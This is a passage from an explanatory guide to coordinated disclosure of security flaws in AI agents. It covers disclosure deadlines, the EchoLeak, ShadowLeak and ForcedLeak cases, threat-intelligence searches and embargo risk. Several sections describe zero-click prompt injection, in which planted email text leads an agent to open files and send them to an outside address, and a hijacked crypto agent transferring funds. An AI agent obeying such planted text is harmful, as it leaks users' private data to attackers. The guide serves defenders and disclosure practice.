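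Unlike the other four policies, OpenAI's gives the vendor no date to plan around. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing, but it keeps a long list of reasons to publish without it, including a vendor's failure to act diligently. A vendor that receives a report therefore knows that OpenAI prefers to cooperate, but has little idea when OpenAI might publish anyway.

Project Zero and CERT/CC disagree most about giving early notice of a flaw to anyone besides the affected vendor. CERT/CC generally informs anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products are unaffected. Project Zero (2019) refuses to give such notice, citing leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include, in a set of answers it has since updated. It now announces within a week of reporting a flaw which product is affected, but withholds the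 technical details. The security company VulnCheck gives vendors 120 days under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and may pass details to its own customers before a patch exists.

Deadlines also differ in how strictly people enforce them. Project Zero counted only ten extensions beyond its normal rules in 2,103 cases. Its current list, *Reporting Transparency*, shows 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had dealt with by 3 November. Nineteen took 30 days or less, and three took more than 90. Another six were past the deadline and still open. These flaws are in products such as phones and operating systems, and a hosted agent may be quicker to fix.

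### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

On 16 November 2026, the company announced tighter outbound terms in Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It argues that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, and that AI can also speed up fixes. The changes are:

- The disclosure window falls from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws, and to 45 for all others.
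- If a maintainer does not respond, Anthropic will aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.
- Once a patch is available, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before it shares full technical details.
- The seven-day window for flaws under active exploitation does not change.

The new terms apply to flaws that Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027. Earlier reports keep their old deadlines. The change does not cover AI-discovered flaws that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Anthropic says it will agree on a different schedule for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

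The researcher in the office agent case doesn't work for Anthropic, but she can use the same terms. She rates the flaw critical and reports it on 4 January 2027, three days after the terms take effect.

| Event | New terms | Old terms |
|---|---|---|
| She contacts a coordinator if the maintainers stay silent | 19 January | 3 February |
| Deadline if there is no patch | 3 February | 4 April |
| Full details if the maintainers release a patch on 20 January | 19 February | 6 March |

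If the maintainers are close to a fix on 3 February, she could give them until 17 February. If she had evidence of attacks from the start, the deadline would be 11 January, or 18 January with the extra week.

The wait after a patch gives the maintainers a strong reason to meet the deadline. If they release a patch on 2 February, the researcher withholds the full details until 4 March. If they miss the 3 February deadline without an extension, she can publish that day, while every copy is still vulnerable.

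Some of these dates would change under another policy. If the patch came out on 20 January, Project Zero would also publish the details on 19 February, because it too waits 30 days after a patch. Without a patch, it would wait until 4 April. Zenity could publish on 20 January, the same day as the patch, which would be reasonable for a hosted agent but would give the 40,000 self-hosting organisations no time to update.

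Anthropic's policy is somewhat unclear about what it will publish when. It aims to share details after 30 or 45 days "or after a patch is released, whichever comes first", but it also waits 30 days after a patch before giving full technical details. VulnCheck complained that an earlier version of the policy seemed to contradict itself. The natural reading is that Anthropic will publish a short notice when the patch comes out and the full details 30 days later. A researcher can avoid this confusion by giving the maintainers both dates.

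Anthropic has also let its own deadlines slip. VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication. In the November announcement, Anthropic acknowledged overdue reports of high and critical severity. It is giving the maintainers another 30 days and will then publish the reports on its dashboard, in line with the new terms from January. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629 of the flaws, about 12%. Maintainers given a 30-day deadline next year may reasonably wonder how firm it is.

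### If the vendor is silent or disagrees

A vendor may not reply because the report went to an address that nobody reads, so the researcher should try a second route before concluding that the vendor is ignoring it. Zenity tries a second route after 15 days. It later publishes a summary of its attempts to make contact, which is a good reason to keep every message and its date.

If the second attempt fails, she can warn the maintainers and publish, or ask a coordinator for help. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes both options. CERT/CC first checks the report and may decline the case. If it accepts, it tries to reach the vendor and plans to publish after 45 days. It usually shows the vendor and the reporter a draft one or two weeks before publication.

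The drawback of asking for help is that the reporter no longer controls the timetable. CERT/CC takes the reporter's comments into account but has the final say on coordination and on what it publishes on its own site. If the office agent's researcher reported the flaw to CERT/CC on 19 January, CERT/CC's 45 days would end on 5 March, a month after her own deadline of 3 February. When she asks for help, she should settle which date applies. Otherwise, CERT/CC might still be trying to reach the maintainers when she publishes.

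Disagreements over severity can move the deadline. Under Anthropic's terms, a medium rating would give the maintainers until 18 February instead of 3 February. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating unless it has credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw. But many disagreements don't affect the deadline. According to GCVE (2025), Microsoft scored EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The first score counts as critical and the second as high, and Anthropic allows 30 days for both.

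When a vendor denies that a flaw is a vulnerability, Project Zero publishes its report along with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. It reasons that a bug with no security impact doesn't need to be kept secret, so a vendor that dismisses a report can't expect it to stay private. Project Zero says this has made vendors assess its reports more carefully.

Applying that rule to every agent flaw would be a mistake, because a vendor may sincerely believe that its model is "behaving as expected" even though strangers can read its users' files. If the office agent's maintainers reject the report, the researcher could send them her results with the harmless email, ask which part they dispute, and seek a coordinator's opinion while keeping the original deadline. If they still disagree on 3 February, she can publish their explanation next to her own, as CERT/CC does with vendors' statements,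 so that readers can judge for themselves.

### How three hosted-agent flaws were handled

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak are the best-documented examples of these steps in hosted agents. Both attacks needed only an email and no click from the user. One company fixed its flaw in stages while staying in touch with the discoverer, and the other fixed its flaw but didn't tell the discoverer for weeks.

| Step | EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | ShadowLeak (ChatGPT Deep Research) |
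|---|---|---|
| Private report | January 2025 | 18 June 2025 |
| Fix | First attempt in April, server-side fix in May | Early August |
| Vendor confirms the fix to the discoverer | No date given | 3 September |
| Publication | 11 June | 18 September |
| Time from report to publication | 131 to 161 days | 92 days |

The security start-up Aim Security found EchoLeak. Its write-up, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), explains that the flaw exposed anything in Copilot's context, including chat history and files it had fetched. As far as its researchers knew, no administrator could have prevented this by changing a setting, so customers depended entirely on Microsoft for a fix.

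*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss called five months very long for such a fix. He thought it took that long partly because the flaw was so new that Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain it to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found further problems in May. Aim waited to publish until the flaw was completely fixed. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the server-side fix to May. A strict 90-day deadline would have expired between 1 April and 1 May, quite possibly before that fix.

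Microsoft reserved a CVE number for EchoLeak on 9 April, nine weeks before it published the flaw, and tagged the record as covering a flaw that exists only in a hosted service. EchoLeak therefore has a public record, which AgentSmith lacked.

The security company Radware (2025) found ShadowLeak, a flaw in an OpenAI agent that researches questions across the web and a user's own accounts. It reported the flaw to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, a platform that passes researchers' reports to companies. Radware's timeline, reproduced in Paganini's *ShadowLeak*, shows that it did not wait for perfect evidence before reporting and sent a more reliable version of the attack a day later.

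OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August but did not tell Radware until 3 September. If a discoverer has promised to wait 30 days after a fix before publishing, a delay like this may use up most of that time before the discoverer learns of the fix. Vendors should tell the discoverer on the day they deploy a fix, and discoverers should keep retesting if they hear nothing.

The third flaw, ForcedLeak, affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. An outsider could trick an agent into sending customer records outside the organisation. Noma Security, which also found AgentSmith, made the flaw public in September 2025, and Salesforce published its own notice. ForcedLeak does not appear to have a CVE, although it exposed data in much the same way as EchoLeak.

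The accounts of EchoLeak and ShadowLeak do not mention the discoverer or the vendor consulting an outside threat-intelligence team before publication. Aim gave *Fortune* the EchoLeak story in advance, and the magazine is the only outsider known to have had early notice. CISA's assessment that nobody was exploiting EchoLeak is dated 14 June, three days after publication. Radware, which discovered ShadowLeak, had its own threat-intelligence expertise. It describes the group that found the flaw as its threat research arm, and its director of cyber threat intelligence commented in the announcement.

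Companies often consult their own analysts without mentioning it, so the silence doesn't prove that nobody checked for attacks. But it leaves the public with little evidence that anyone did. Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers, but the published accounts don't explain how it knew. For ShadowLeak, The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* quotes no such assurance from OpenAI. A Radware spokesperson said that the company had not seen attackers use the flaw. However, Radware had explained that the data left from OpenAI's servers and that customers' networks would show no trace of the theft, so only OpenAI was in a good position to check.

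## Working with a threat-intelligence team before publication

Neither the researcher studying the office agent nor its maintainers can tell whether attackers have already reached the 40,000 self-hosted copies. A threat-intelligence team that monitors many organisations may be able to find out more. But consulting one means another party learns about an unfixed flaw, so the researcher should decide in advance what to ask and how each answer would change her plans.

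### OWASP's tracker and its threat-intelligence initiative

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, which covers applications built on agents, keeps a public table of agent exploits and incidents called the ASI tracker. A note at the top directs contributors to the project's cyber threat intelligence (CTI) initiative to discuss "any aspects relating to incident response". The note was already there in September 2025, when *Update ASI_Agentic_Exploits_Incidents.md* (almogbhl, 2025) revised the table.

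Incident response means investigating and containing an attack. A flaw that nobody has exploited is not an incident, so this instruction alone gives the researcher no reason to contact the CTI initiative about a new vulnerability. But she needs a threat-intelligence team to find out whether anyone has exploited it. If she waits for signs of an attack before asking, she may publish the vulnerability first.

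The tracker has three rules for entries, which ppcvote (2026), in *ASI Tracker*, quotes in a proposal to add three incidents:

- Entries must refer to other vendors' work without repeating it.
- They must analyse the threat to agents in particular, beyond general labels such as "data leak" or "prompt injection".
- They must concern agents, as distinct from simple chatbots.

Because of the first rule, entries normally describe flaws that someone has already published, so confidential reports don't belong in the tracker. One of the proposed incidents shows why the second rule is needed. In March 2025, an attacker broke into the control panel of AIXBT, a cryptocurrency agent, and queued two fraudulent prompts. The agent then transferred about $106,000. An entry that mentioned only the stolen login would have left out how the attacker used the agent.

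Each entry can link to the vendor's notice, the CVE record and the discoverer's account. In the first version of the tracker with all three fields, four of the 13 entries had every link and five had only the discoverer's account. Those five included AgentSmith and the GitHub hijack, so analysts can use the tracker to find flaws that have no CVE. almogbhl also corrected a CVE number that was missing its last digit. An analyst who relied on the old number would have looked up the wrong flaw.

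The CTI initiative studies how well language models, including those without ethical guardrails, can write exploits for newly disclosed vulnerabilities, according to OWASP's *AI Threat Intelligence and Response*. It also convened the experts who wrote the GenAI Incident Response Guide (OWASP, *AI Threat Intelligence*), which helps explain why the tracker sends incident-response questions there. Its members might be able to tell the researcher how quickly an attacker could turn the maintainers' fix into an exploit. Its stated purpose doesn't include searching logs or reviewing flaws before publication. Its bi-weekly meeting is open, so it is a poor place to discuss an unfixed flaw.

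There appears to be no public record of the discussion that the tracker's note calls for. The proposal to add AIXBT has one participant and no exchange with the CTI initiative, though all three of its incidents were already public. People could also have talked in the initiative's Slack channel without leaving a public record. OWASP's note therefore shows that one agent-security project sees a role for threat intelligence, but gives no evidence of how well such consultation works.

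For the office agent, the researcher needs a team with data to search, such as one at a security company whose customers use the agent. One team is enough to begin with, and sharing the vulnerability more widely raises further questions about trust and fairness.

### What the discoverer sends

The researcher should first check that she is allowed to tell anyone. Under terms like those in Anthropic's inbound policy, she would need the vendor's permission. Even if she doesn't need permission, she should tell the maintainers, because they can search their hosted logs for the same traces.

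The team needs to recognise the attack, which takes less information than reproducing it. At first, she can leave out the planted text and send something like this, again with invented values:

| What she sends | Office agent | How the team uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | Releases 3.0 to 3.2 | To find customers at risk |
| Earliest possible attack | 1 September 2026, when release 3.0 came out | To decide how far back to search |
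| Exposure | Any file the user can open, with no click needed | To judge the possible harm |
| Traces | The agent reads an outside email, opens files nobody asked for, then contacts an address new to that organisation | To search logs and write detection rules |
| Known tests | Her runs on 2 and 3 January, and any by the maintainers | To avoid mistaking tests for attacks |
| Status | No fix yet, publication planned for 3 February | To plan its own work |
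| Label | TLP:AMBER+STRICT | To know who may see the report |

The version numbers can go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) covers a survey in which seven agent projects released updates daily or faster, and one averaged a release every eight hours. At that rate, a project would release 90 versions during a 30-day disclosure window. The researcher should therefore identify the code change that introduced the flaw, if possible, so that the team can work out whether a version is affected.

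The product's name may not be enough to identify the flaw either. The same survey counted 57 security advisories for the workflow platform n8n and 22 for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, though high counts may reflect openness as much as poor security. An analyst who hears only "the n8n flaw" can't tell which one it is. If the maintainers reserve a CVE number early, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak, everyone involved can use it in private until publication.

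Under the Traffic Light Protocol, TLP:RED would restrict the report to the individuals who receive it, so they couldn't share it with the colleagues who run the search. TLP:AMBER+STRICT lets them share it within their organisation but not with customers. Packt's *Threat intelligence sharing* describes the protocol as a tool for people, poorly suited to automatic exchange between systems. If the team's software automatically forwards new indicators to customers, the label on an email may not stop it. The researcher should also state plainly that no rule based on her report may go to customers before an agreed date.

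### What the team does

The UK Home Office's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020) explains that knowing attackers' methods helps defenders anticipate them on a network, and knowing attackers' intent and capability helps defenders respond appropriately to a breach. A threat-intelligence team can help with an unpublished flaw in four ways.

**The team searches past data for earlier exploitation.** The value of this search depends on how many installations the team can see. Suppose its customers include 400 of the 40,000 organisations that use the agent, or 1%. If attackers had already hit 100 organisations chosen at random, there would be a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none was a customer. If they had hit only ten, the chance would be 90%. With 100 victims, the team would need almost 1,200 of these organisations as customers to have a 95% chance that at least one victim was a customer. Real attackers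 don't choose at random, so a team whose customers are mostly banks may see an attack on banks early and miss one on universities completely.

The threat-intelligence team checks whether attackers are discussing the method. General talk about prompt injection means little, because the technique is widely known. A message that names the office agent or describes the same combination of tools is much more worrying. Analysts have to search without revealing the flaw, because asking about it on a forum may tell attackers where to look.

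The threat-intelligence team drafts detection rules. Suppose the hosted service carries out 200,000 tasks a day, and in one of every 200, the agent legitimately reads an outside email and then contacts an outside address. A rule that flags this sequence would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. If only 2% of those tasks involve an address new to the organisation, adding that condition would cut the number to 20, which a small team could check by hand. The stricter rule would miss an attacker who used an address the organisation already trusted.

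The team can first test a rule for detecting leaks on the runs from the researcher's earlier experiment. A good rule should flag the 14 runs in which files leaked and none of the others. Six of the others were failed attempts. To find similar attempts in the wild, the team needs a second rule that detects the planted text or unusual file access, even if no data leaked.

The threat-intelligence team advises on urgency, and its advice should state what the team searched, over what period and for how many organisations. "We found nothing in four months of tool-call logs from 400 customers" is more useful to the maintainers than "We are not aware of any exploitation", which could describe the same search or no search at all.

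### How the answer changes the timetable

Suppose the team replies on 12 January, eight days after the researcher reported the flaw. She is using Anthropic's new terms, which give the maintainers until 3 February.

| Team's answer | Meaning for the office agent | Change to the timetable |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | No matches in the data it could search | Keep 3 February and continue searching |
| Probing | Someone has sent planted text, but no files are known to have left | Limit the agent's tools within days, and keep 3 February as the latest date |
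| Confirmed attacks | Files have left at least one organisation | Publish by 19 January, or 26 January with the extra week |

If the team finds no sign of attacks, the maintainers may ask for more time to build a better fix. This request is reasonable if the team can see most installations, but weak if it can see only 1% of them. An attack could also begin the day after the team checks, so the team should leave its detection rules running and report again shortly before publication.

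Probing is harder to interpret because the planted text may have come from another researcher, or from an attacker whose attempt happened to fail. The researcher's own attack failed in 30% of runs, so a single failure is weak evidence of the sender's ability. An attack as reliable as hers would fail five times in a row only about 0.2% of the time (0.3^5), so a sender who does so probably has a weaker method or is targeting copies with safer settings.

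Probing doesn't clearly trigger the seven-day deadline that Anthropic and Project Zero set for flaws under attack, so the parties have to use their judgment. The office agent's maintainers could quickly release an update that requires approval before data leaves, even if they need until February for a complete fix. They would have to give self-hosting users a reason to install it, so they should publish a short notice with the update. The researcher can still withhold the details.

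After a confirmed attack, the seven days should run from when the maintainers receive the evidence, which gives the 19 January date. In the six-event model, the attack (event A) would have come before the fix, its installation, publication and any public exploit. Four of the twelve preferences could then no longer be met, so the best possible score for a self-hosted copy falls from eleven to seven, or to six if the attacks began before the maintainers knew of the flaw. The parties can still control how soon users protect themselves. If there is no fix on 19 January, the notice should include instructions for users to disconnect the document store or stop the agent from reading outside mail.

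Sometimes a team can confirm attempts but can't tell whether they succeeded, as happened to AWS with the PHP flaws. If the available logs couldn't have shown a successful theft, the timetable for confirmed attacks is the safer choice. An unnecessary early notice would make some work for users and give attackers a hint, but waiting wrongly could leave thousands of organisations exposed for another two weeks.

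Before anyone shortens the deadline, the maintainers should see at least one matching trace with the private data removed. A faulty rule could otherwise force them to publish before they have a fix. This evidence can also settle a dispute over severity.

### Why attacks on agents are hard to trace

Threat-intelligence teams are used to exchanging indicators that a computer can match exactly. The UK government's *Cyber threat intelligence information sharing guide* lists IP addresses, domain names, email addresses and file hashes (short fingerprints that identify a file). The office-agent attack may give teams an outside address to search for, but it leaves no malware file to fingerprint, because the program that opens and sends the files is one the organisation chose to install. An attacker can also reword the planted text for every email.

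The agent also acts under a delegated identity, meaning it uses permissions a person has given it. If Maria's agent opens a salary file, the document store may record only that Maria opened it. An analyst would need the agent's log to see that the action followed an email from a stranger and that Maria never asked for the file.

With a hosted agent, the vendor often holds the only copy of that log, as in the ShadowLeak case. An outside team could still help by describing the pattern to look for and asking the vendor to search for it. The public would then depend on the vendor to report the result honestly. With a self-hosted agent, the logs are spread across thousands of organisations, some of which may not keep any.

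Existing formats only partly solve the problem. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a scheme for sharing AI incidents within a trusted community. The scheme uses STIX, a standard format for threat information that security software can read automatically, and covers the affected system and users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. It predates most work on reporting attacks against agents, so a team might use it for the destination address but have to describe the sequence of tool calls separately.

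### What experts want incident reports to contain

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, tried to establish what an agent incident report should contain. Two editorial authors compared AI systems in general with AI agents, using OECD and EU definitions, and combined this with input from 23 experts in academia and industry. The experts appear to be the paper's other 23 authors, who include people from Microsoft's Security Response Center, Snyk, IBM and several universities, as well as Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative.

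Each expert contributed within their own field and did not necessarily endorse the rest of the paper. The paper is best read as a collection of informed advice. It did not test whether investigators who had the recommended information solved more cases.

Above all, a report should describe the trajectory, the sequence of steps that led to the harm. One input and one output may be enough for a simpler AI system, but an agent may read a document, store something in its memory and act on it many steps later. Pustozerova and colleagues found no standard for reporting security incidents involving agents. They noted that MITRE's earlier work covered AI systems but not the features specific to agents.

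Applied to the office agent, their suggestions would help a threat-intelligence team answer questions like these:

| Information | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Messages and execution logs | Which email contained the planted text? |
| Tool calls, with tool versions | Which files did the agent open, and where did it send them? |
| Memory reads and writes | Did text from an earlier task cause this one? |
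| Delegation and trust boundaries | Whose permissions did the agent use, and who gave it the task? |
| Communication between agents | Did another agent pass the instruction on? |
| Actual and possible autonomy | Did anyone approve the transfer, and could the agent have acted without approval? |

Ezell and colleagues' earlier framework for agent incidents focused on events other than attacks. Pustozerova and colleagues added memory access to reveal tampering, delegation to find where a breach began, and communication between agents to identify threats that arise from their interaction.

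Even complete logs can show events in the wrong order. The paper warns that an incident may involve several systems running in parallel, with delays and clocks that disagree. If the document store's clock is two minutes behind the agent's, a file that the agent opened one minute after reading the email will appear to have been opened one minute before it, and a rule that depends on the order will miss the attack. The team should ask how well the clocks agree before it reports "no sign".

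Logs also expire. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to keep logs from high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but doesn't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that six months may be too short to recognise a gradual attack. The EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and an ordinary office agent may never count as high-risk. For now, the organisations in the example decide how long to keep logs, subject to other laws.

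AgentSmith became public more than seven months after LangChain fixed it, so a customer who kept logs for six months and first heard about the flaw at publication would have had no logs from before the fix. For EchoLeak, such a customer's logs would have reached back only about three to seven weeks before Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft. The risk of losing logs is one of the strongest reasons to consult a threat-intelligence team early. Even if the team finds nothing, it can ask organisations to preserve their logs, perhaps without identifying the flaw.

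The paper also gives a reason to expect many searches to find nothing. It reports relatively few documented attacks on AI systems and agents in real use, and cites research showing that attackers preferred easier methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. That research dates from 2023 and 2024, before organisations used agents as widely as they do now. It is weak evidence about the office agent, because exploiting that agent's flaw requires only an email and so may be as easy as phishing.

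### What CoSAI asks organisations to log

Organisations have to prepare before anyone reports a flaw, because they can't recover information they never recorded. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which brings together companies, governments and academics, released its guidance in November 2025 (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing*, 2025). Its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) covers AI systems in general and discusses the added difficulties of agents.

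Its summary recommends that organisations expand their prompt logs, content-filter records and tooling traces. For the office agent, the prompt log would contain the planted email, the filter record would show whether the filter had raised an alarm, and the tooling trace would list the files and the destination. An analyst needs to connect all three, because a file access looks normal without the prompt, and a suspicious prompt doesn't prove that any data left. Giving each task an identifier that appears in every log would make this much easier and reduce reliance on synchronised clocks.

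CoSAI also recommends monitoring for signs that data is leaving and setting up channels for internal reports, user complaints and vendor alerts. A company with no one to receive alerts will gain little from early notice, even if the detection rule is good.

The same framework lists temporary measures an organisation can take after detecting an incident, such as disabling tools, returning to an earlier model or requiring human approval. Disabling a tool is the most promising measure for the office agent, because other models follow the planted text too. CoSAI advises organisations to decide beforehand who has the authority to disable a system. In its example, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does the work, and legal staff advise. If the office agent's maintainers have only seven days, users should already know who can switch off the document store.

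### Protecting the evidence

The most useful logs are also the most sensitive. A prompt log from an office agent may contain customers' messages, medical details or the contents of a contract. Sending it to a threat-intelligence team could expose the data the attacker wanted. Pustozerova and colleagues note that incident reports must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and that investigators' need for evidence may conflict with protecting privacy and trade secrets.

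The parties can avoid much of this by moving the rule to the data:

1. The team writes a search rule from the researcher's description.
2. The maintainers run it on their hosted logs, and any customers the team has permission to involve run it on their own.
3. Each of them returns the number of tasks searched, the number of matches and the dates.
4. If there are matches, they share the outsider's email and the destination address first, with names removed, and keep the users' files to themselves.
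5. The team asks for more only if it can't otherwise tell an attack from normal use.

Having customers run a rule protects users better than sharing a collection of prompts, but it reveals the rule to those customers. A skilled reader may be able to work out the flaw from a precise rule. The maintainers can run the rule on their own hosted service first, which adds nobody to the embargo, and involve customers only if the first results justify it.

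The experts in the study also warned that reports could leak and that attackers could target the reporting system. A team that stores details of many unfixed agent flaws would be a valuable target. Prompt injection adds a less familiar danger, because the planted text in a report could affect an agent that an analyst uses to summarise the report. The researcher should mark that text clearly and send it separately from her description. The analysts should open the text only with software that has no access to their mailbox, files or other cases.

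## Choosing who else is told early, and on what terms

Suppose the threat-intelligence team finds no sign of attacks, and the office agent's maintainers plan to release their fix on 3 February. So far only the researcher, the maintainers and the team know about the flaw. Telling other organisations now would give them the remaining weeks to prepare. For example, a company that runs the agent for thousands of customers could test the fix, and a mail-filtering company could get ready to block the planted emails. But an embargo can't include everyone, and each added party makes a leak more likely, as Moussouris (2026) points out in *PHP2Shell*.

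### OpenAI's five stages

In October 2026, OpenAI proposed a procedure for choosing who hears early. It had just spent two months working on the PHP flaws with maintainers, researchers and security companies such as Wiz and Cloudflare, as OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes. The procedure is for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out its five stages:

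1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use advanced AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Affected organisations get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix for an older release, and a security company might write rules that block attacks.
3. Responders bring in governments. For PHP, these included CISA, two White House bodies and international partners.
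4. Once the fix and the publication plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the fix comes out, responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

OpenAI would apply three criteria to each possible recipient: whether it protects other organisations, how much time it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep the details confidential. Similar organisations should get similar treatment, and the maintainers have the final say.

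Maintainers are a sensible choice to decide who else is told early, since they usually know who redistributes their software, but they are not always neutral. The office agent's maintainers sell a hosted service, so a company that hosts the agent for others is both a competitor and a useful company to warn. If the maintainers leave that company out, they should be able to give the researcher a reason that would also exclude similar companies.

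Each recipient gets only the detail its job requires. An analyst searching for past attacks may need only log entries that show signs of one, while a company testing a filter may need a working proof of concept. This limits what a careless recipient can give away, but OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". In the PHP case, according to Moussouris, the security company Chainguard heard only that a PHP flaw was coming and found it that night with an AI model. The office agent's maintainers should therefore get a company's agreement to the embargo before they name the product.

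OpenAI would reconsider the timetable if attackers exploited the flaw, if it leaked, if a public patch revealed it, or if slow repairs increased the risk to users. Public patches are especially likely to reveal flaws in open-source agents, so maintainers should prepare the fix in a private copy of the code.

The framework draws on a single case, and OpenAI is still asking for advice on how long disclosure windows should be and how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks. The framework also suits installed software best, because the vendor of a purely hosted agent can deploy the fix itself and seldom has a reason to tell distributors or operators beforehand.

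### Recipients for the office agent

Here is how the three criteria might apply to four organisations that could ask for early notice. The details are invented.

| Organisation | Whom it can protect | Time needed | Ability to keep the secret | Told on | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | 6,000 organisations whose copies it runs | 10 days | Two named engineers | 24 January | The fix and a test for it |
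| Mail-filtering company | 9,000 organisations, partly | 3 days | Can hold back new rules | 31 January | Samples of the planted text |
| Volunteers who package the agent for Linux | Anyone who installs their package | 3 days | Private security list | 31 January | The fix |
| Large bank | Itself | 1 day | Excellent | 3 February | The public notice |

The hosting company hears first because it needs the most time and can update 15% of all self-hosted copies at once. The bank has to wait, even though it is the best at keeping secrets, because telling it early would protect only one organisation.

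The mail-filtering company is a harder case. A filter will catch only some attacks, because an attacker can reword the planted text. Samples written for one agent's tools may also reveal which agent is vulnerable. If the company could do its job with a more general description, the maintainers should send that instead of the samples.

### Microsoft's programme and the SharePoint attacks

Microsoft uses a standing group instead of choosing recipients for each flaw. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft products so that they can protect their customers sooner. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2025), members in China used to receive these details at least 24 hours before the public. A standing group saves time because Microsoft already has contracts with its members, but an untrustworthy member can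 get early details of one flaw after another.

In July 2025, attackers broke into more than 400 companies and government agencies through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Microsoft blamed state-sponsored Chinese hackers and investigated whether a MAPP member had leaked the details. The timing was suspicious:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
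| May | A researcher demonstrates the main flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin and discloses it responsibly |
| 7 July | Some MAPP members receive details, and the first known attacks begin hours later |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases a patch, which attackers get around |
| Later in July | Microsoft releases a stronger patch and restricts some members' access |

The sequence on 7 July comes from MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. ProPublica also reports that Microsoft traced the attacks to that date and that hackers bypassed the first patch.

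A leak would explain the timing, but so would other explanations. Someone had had the flaw in their notes since at least May, and attackers could have found it independently. Microsoft's date is also only that of the earliest attack it could find, and if the attacks began on 6 July, the apparent link to the notice would disappear. Once the first patch was public, attackers could study it and find a way around it without help from anyone in MAPP.

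Microsoft never publicly established that a member had leaked the flaw. Its spokesperson, David Cuddy, would not discuss the findings and said there were "multiple working theories on the cause". SC Magazine UK's *Microsoft Restricts Chinese Firms' Early Vulnerability Warning System Access* refers only to a belief that a leak may have led to the attacks. Earlier incidents made the suspicion more plausible. In 2012, Microsoft accused the Chinese company DPtech of breaking its confidentiality agreement, and in 2021 it suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking flaws in its Exchange mail servers.

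Microsoft restricted access anyway. Members in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to their governments no longer receive proofs of concept or advance notice. They get a general written description when the patch is released. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, welcomed the change because he thinks Chinese members have to respond to government incentives. However, the restricted members' customers may get protection later.

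This decision was reasonable even without proof, because a vendor choosing recipients needs to estimate who might leak, which requires less evidence than accusing a company of having leaked. The office agent's maintainers could likewise leave out a company whose government might demand the details, without accusing the company of anything.

### How the size of the group affects the risk

The maintainers can estimate how much risk early notice adds. Suppose each recipient has a 0.01% chance of leaking the flaw on any given day. If *n* recipients know about it for *d* days, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9999^(*n* × *d*).

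| Plan | Chance of a leak | Average time exposed before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 5 recipients for 30 days | 1.5% | 5 hours |
| 200 recipients for 30 days | 45% | 7.4 days |
| 200 recipients for 3 days | 5.8% | 2 hours |
| 5 recipients for 30 days, plus 195 for the last 3 days | 7.1% | 7 hours |

The last column is the average time between the first leak and the fix on 3 February, counted as zero if nobody leaks. Telling 200 organisations about the flaw at the end of January would be far safer than telling them at the start, because there would be fewer days on which someone could leak it and attackers would have less time to use what they learn. By 31 January the maintainers should also have a nearly finished fix, which they could release early if the flaw leaked.

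The 0.01% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. With 200 recipients over 30 days, the chance of a leak would be 5.8% at a daily rate of 0.001%, and a leak would be almost certain at 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that every recipient is equally careful, that the risk is the same every day and that leaks are independent of each other. None of this is quite true. A recipient that must pass the details to someone else is a much bigger risk than the average, and one break-in at a shared mailing list could expose everything at once.

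The daily risk probably rises near the end, when recipients are building updates and drafting announcements. Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, gives two examples. In 2018, the embargo on the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown broke six days early after months of secrecy. In November 2026, a company blogged about a serious flaw roughly six hours before the vendor released its patch. These are only examples that an angry insider remembered, but they suggest that assuming a constant daily risk slightly understates the risk of late notice.

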